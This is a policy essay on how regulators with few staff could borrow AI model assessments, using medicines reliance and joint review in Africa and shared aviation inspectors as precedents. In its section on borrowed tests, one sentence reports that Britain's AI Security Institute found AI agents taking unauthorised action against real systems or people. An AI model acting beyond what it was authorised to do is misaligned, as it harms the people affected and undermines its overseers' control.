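A health regulator that lists the general-purpose models in its approved products still has to judge whether those models are safe to use, and most health regulators could not test one. Many medicines and aviation regulators have lacked enough chemists or flight inspectors for decades, so they use other countries' assessments or pool their staff. Published operating data from several of these arrangements show how much work borrowing saves and how much the borrower still has to do.

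### How South Africa borrows a drug review

SAHPRA, South Africa's health products regulator, opened in 2018 with about 16,000 unfinished applications from its predecessor, which had reviewed every drug in full. It cleared them by December 2022, partly through reliance, which an amendment to the medicines law had made legal. Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance*, describe the process:

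1. The company applies to SAHPRA and attaches the unredacted report that a recognised authority wrote when it approved the drug. Most of these reports came from the European Medicines Agency.
2. SAHPRA's reviewers check that the product is essentially identical to the one the foreign authority approved.
3. They assess anything specific to South Africa, such as whether the drug stays stable in the local climate.
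4. They send the company their questions and review its answers.
5. SAHPRA makes its own decision and remains accountable for it, even if the foreign report was wrong.

New drugs that went through this shorter review took a median of 446 days to approve, compared with 619 days for a full review. SAHPRA needs about six months to finish inspecting a factory itself, but two or three hours to review another authority's inspection.

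The comparison probably overstates the benefit of reliance. SAHPRA staff co-wrote the study, and companies were not assigned to the two routes at random. One reviewer said the quality of the paperwork depended on whether the applicant was "well known, well established, and well capitalized". Some of the 173-day difference may therefore come from better applications.

A shortage of usable reports limited SAHPRA more than review speed did. Only 20–30% of applications came with one. Companies signed more than 130 letters allowing SAHPRA to request reports directly from foreign authorities, but fewer than five arrived that way. If a quarter of applications qualify and each saves 173 days, the average saving across all applications is only about 43 days.

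South African reviewers also disagreed with the authorities they relied on. In 37 of 50 cases, SAHPRA's list of patients who should not take the drug differed from the foreign one, usually because SAHPRA had added to it. Danks and colleagues attribute this partly to mistrust of reliance, though they accept that local patients may differ. Always agreeing with the foreign report would save reviewers more time, but they would catch fewer local problems.

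### Reviews that several countries do together

Under reliance, a regulator uses work that a stronger regulator has already finished, while joint review divides new work among regulators that may all be short of staff. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started a joint review scheme, ZaZiBoNa, in 2013, and most of southern Africa has since joined.

Under ZaZiBoNa, a company sends the same application to at least two member countries. One country reviews it, another checks the review, and WHO checks the quality of both reports. Assessors from all the members then discuss the product at a quarterly meeting and recommend whether to approve it, but each country makes its own decision. Because ZaZiBoNa has no legal powers, governments could join without giving up control or fees.

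According to Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa*, ZaZiBoNa finished reviewing 203 products in its first six years, recommending 56% and rejecting 20%. Companies withdrew the rest. The median time to a recommendation was nine months in most years but 18 months in 2018. These times leave out the reviews countries do before the joint meeting and the national decisions after it.

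Countries need some expertise of their own to participate fully. An active member must have a law on registering medicines and staff who can assess applications or inspect factories. Countries without these, which in 2020 included Angola and Madagascar, can only observe.

ZaZiBoNa, a scheme for assessing medicines jointly, is cheap. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 earlier documents, reports a cost of $2,768 per recommendation, but also that only 152 of 235 jointly assessed products went on to be registered. The scheme also handles only a small share of the total workload. In Zimbabwe, one of its founders, it accounted for between 4% and 11% of yearly registrations from 2017 to 2019, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*.

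East Africa's scheme has the same weakness at the national stage. Its median joint review time fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023, but countries then took a median of seven months to register a recommended product, against a target of three. *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* recommends a legally binding regional framework, which would speed up decisions but reduce the national control that made joining easy.

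Joint factory inspections also train staff. East African teams pair two inspectors from experienced regulators with one from a weaker regulator. Mashingia, Aineplan and colleagues (2025), in *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)*, report that Burundi took part, although its medicines regulator had only 33 staff and two factory inspectors. Uganda, which runs the joint inspections, had 37 inspectors. A very small regulator can therefore take part if a larger one organises the work.

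The African Medicines Agency now aims to do this for the whole continent. African governments adopted its treaty in 2019. The agency began operating in October 2025, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026) reports that 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the treaty by late October 2026.

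That month the agency set up seven expert committees, one of them for medical devices, diagnostics and emerging technologies. Countries keep responsibility for their own decisions, according to allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (2026). The devices committee would be an obvious place to review an AI triage tool once on behalf of many countries. But *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health* describes the agency's joint reviews and shared inspections as at an early or pilot stage in 2026.

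### Aviation inspectors who cross borders

Several groups of countries share aviation inspectors through regional safety bodies. ICAO distinguishes three levels of sharing, in which the regional body advises its members, carries out inspections for them, or issues certificates on their behalf. The state remains responsible to ICAO for the result at every level.

East Africa's aviation body, founded in 2007, drafts common rules and helps members lend one another inspectors, but each country keeps its own licensing powers. Six small Eastern Caribbean states share a single aviation authority because none has enough aircraft to keep a full set of inspectors busy.

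It is hard to tell whether these bodies raise members' audit scores. Tanzania scored about 38% in 2013, six years after East Africa's body opened, then 64% in 2017 and 87% in 2023. The regional body may have helped, but Tanzania was also improving its own authority. No published study appears to compare members with similar countries outside such bodies.

Sharing also spreads the consequences of failure. In 2020 the United States lowered the aviation safety rating of the Eastern Caribbean states as a group because they depend on the same authority. A shared AI unit that wrongly cleared a model would mislead every regulator that relied on it.

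### What an AI regulator can borrow today

A medicines regulator can rely on another body's finding that a specific product passed an agreed test. AI regulators have nothing quite like this yet. The table shows what five possible sources of expertise offer a regulator in a middle-income country.

| Source | Who has access | What it shares now | Can a regulator act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The Office sees providers' confidential reports, and outsiders see what is published | Guidance, public summaries and any published decisions | As evidence only, because EU orders have no force abroad |
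| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Member governments' institutes | Test methods and published results of joint tests | As evidence only |
| HealthAI's regulatory network | Health regulators that join | Experience, with early warnings planned | Only through its own device or hospital law |
| Third-party evaluators | Whoever pays them, if the owner of the system allows access | Reports, many of them unpublished | Yes, if it can require firms to commission the report |
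| Shared technical unit | Regulators in the same country | Tests and advice on request | Yes, under each regulator's own powers |

**The EU AI Office** has the strongest position because it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and, since August 2026, fine them. Providers that signed the EU's code of practice give the Office detailed safety reports on their most advanced models, but they have to publish summaries only where this is necessary for safety. The AI Act lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. A middle-income country would need to sign such an agreement first, and SAHPRA's 130 letters suggest that a regulator allowed to ask for a report will not necessarily receive it.

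Regulators could also work through local firms. The Act requires providers to give technical information to companies that build products on their models. A central bank or health regulator could tell the firms it licenses to buy only from providers that supply the European version of this information, and then ask to see it.

The International Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has already produced test results useful to poorer countries. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief by Talita Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a joint test in 2025 by institutes and agencies from nine members, including Kenya. The test covered safeguards against five kinds of harm in ten languages, among them Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Safeguards were weaker outside English, and the testers concluded that machine-translated test data were not good enough.

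Kenya's bank supervisor could cite that result when asking a bank to test its assistant in Kiswahili, but not as proof that the bank's assistant was unsafe, because a test of general safeguards gives little evidence of whether a complaints tool sorts messages correctly. By Dias's count, Kenya is the only developing country in the network, although India and China also have AI safety institutes.

HealthAI, a non-profit organisation based in Geneva, launched its network of health regulators in 2025, and Britain's medicines regulator was the first to join. The network's main promise is that members will warn one another when an AI tool goes wrong. A small regulator could then learn cheaply that a triage tool has failed elsewhere. But a warning requires someone to have recorded the model's name, and in the faulty-update case the clinic's form had no field for it. There is not yet enough public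 operating data to judge whether the warnings work.

**Third-party evaluators** can test a released model by paying for access like any other customer, but they usually need the owner's consent to examine a deployed system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount that Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records. It was refused access and published its methods and human rights findings instead. A regulator can address such refusals by making an audit a condition of a licence. Private chats are harder to obtain as evidence, because American law generally stops American companies from handing users' communications to a foreign government without a treaty or special agreement.

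Evaluators also need somewhere to practise. In 2025 Singapore paired 17 organisations that used AI with 16 testing firms. The exercise showed that the acceptable error rate depends on the use, since a mistake that is tolerable in a customer-service chatbot may be dangerous in a clinic. A foreign evaluator can measure the error rate, but a local regulator still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

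**A shared technical unit** is the most useful of the five for investigating a particular failure, because it can work on a regulator's own files. France has had one, PEReN, since 2020. Its few dozen staff, mostly data scientists, do technical work for ministries and for regulators of competition, media, telecoms and data protection, but PEReN cannot issue fines itself.

PEReN is evidence that the arrangement can work, but because France is rich, it is weaker evidence that a lower-capacity state could staff it. Chile has a cheaper arrangement, in which GobLab, a laboratory at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, has worked with public bodies since 2021 to check more than a dozen of their models for bias and transparency. GobLab publishes short case summaries rather than full audits, and it mostly helps agencies that use models, not regulators that investigate other organizations' models. A government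 could still contract such a laboratory to serve its regulators while it decides whether to hire its own team.

### Why a borrowed test may not fit

One objection to borrowing is that foreign tests miss local languages and uses. Fairness tests written for Western countries usually check for bias by race, sex and disability, but not by caste. Indian researchers who adapted a standard test had to check every question for relevance, translate the set into seven languages, have people correct the translations and design new scores. Similarly, studies of commercial face-recognition services found that accuracy fell sharply on Indian faces.

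Medicines regulators that borrow another agency's report add a small local check, as SAHPRA does for climate. An AI regulator could similarly test an assistant on a sample of real messages in the languages its citizens mix. This is much cheaper than a general evaluation. Stanford's broad comparison of 30 models cost $38,001 in access fees and used an estimated 19,500 hours on specialised chips. A local check of one assistant might need a few hundred messages, and most of the cost would be the time people spend reading the answers.

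A second problem, which is harder to fix, is that the borrowed report has to describe the model local firms are using. SAHPRA's reviewers named changes made after the foreign approval as a major concern, and drugs change far less often than AI models do. A review that took 259 days, like East Africa's joint review, would often finish after the model was no longer in use. A shared AI test would have to finish within weeks, and its report would have to name the exact version and settings tested.

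An authority that lends expertise also decides what that expertise covers. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, AI safety institutes have average budgets of about $10 million, concentrate on dangers from the most advanced models, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and do not monitor systems already in use. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during its tests. Such findings matter to every country, but they would not help a transport inspector work out why a dispatch system keeps missing notes about brakes.

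Depending on a few regulators for reviews makes this worse. *Charting a new course* notes that, as of October 2025, no African medicines regulator had WHO's highest standing, which marks a regulator that others can rely on. African regulators therefore mostly use reviews from richer countries, which review drugs for their own patients first.

Joint review best answers this objection. ZaZiBoNa's members chose to cover medicines for their region's main diseases, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and 95% of the products they considered in the first six years were generics, which are cheaper copies of existing drugs. Regulators from countries that share a language could similarly choose to test the assistants their own banks and clinics use, but they would have to pay for it. Dias puts the initial allocations for AI trust and safety at roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil,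 against $65 million for Britain's institute in 2025.

Using borrowed test reports also takes skill. Staff have to notice when a report covers an older version, when the tests were only in English, or when a low failure rate comes from easy questions. Reading a report well is easier than running the tests, however, and regulators learn it with practice. South African reviewers said that foreign reports taught new staff how to assess a drug and write better questions. The danger is greatest for a regulator with nobody who can understand the reports, because it may trust a weak test as much as a strong one.

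### The smallest team that could do this

Suppose a country uses reliance for general-purpose AI in health, transport and finance. The volumes below are invented to illustrate which parts of the work take the most time.

| Task | Amount per year | Days each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading foreign reports on models in local use | 40 reports | 3 | 120 |
| Checking new versions in local languages | 20 versions | 6 | 120 |
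| Helping regulators with suspected AI failures | 36 cases | 3 | 108 |
| Negotiating access, attending joint tests and keeping a list of models in use | – | – | 92 |
| **Total** | | | **440** |

The six-day estimate for a language check assumes 250 local messages, each run through the old and new versions of the model, which gives 500 answers. If two people each spend two minutes on every answer, reading takes 33 hours in total, or about four days of work. Preparing the messages takes another two days.

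At 200 working days per person, the total is 2.2 people, so the country needs at least three. Two should be able to test models, and the third should be a lawyer or experienced official who can negotiate agreements and write requests to firms. The second tester is mainly a backup. If a quarter of trained staff leave every year, a team with one tester has a 25% chance of losing that person in any given year. With two testers, the chance of losing both is about 6%, assuming they leave independently.

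Each of the three regulators would also need one person to spend about a day a week bringing cases to the team and acting on its answers. That adds 0.6 of a post, for a total of 3.6 posts. This is a minimum, and it assumes that useful foreign reports exist, which is not yet true for most uses of AI.

If the workload halved, two people could do the work, but the country would still want three for cover. If it doubled, the country would need five, the same number assumed for the independent testing team in the earlier staffing example, but they would still rely on other people's tests for the most dangerous abilities. Three people could not replace an institute that tests new models before release.

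Where the three experts worked would matter. A central bank could probably pay them the most and could already ask banks for their contracts with AI suppliers. But the team might then put the banks' problems ahead of a clinic's triage tool, so the government would need to reserve part of its time for the health and transport regulators and publish how long each regulator's requests take.
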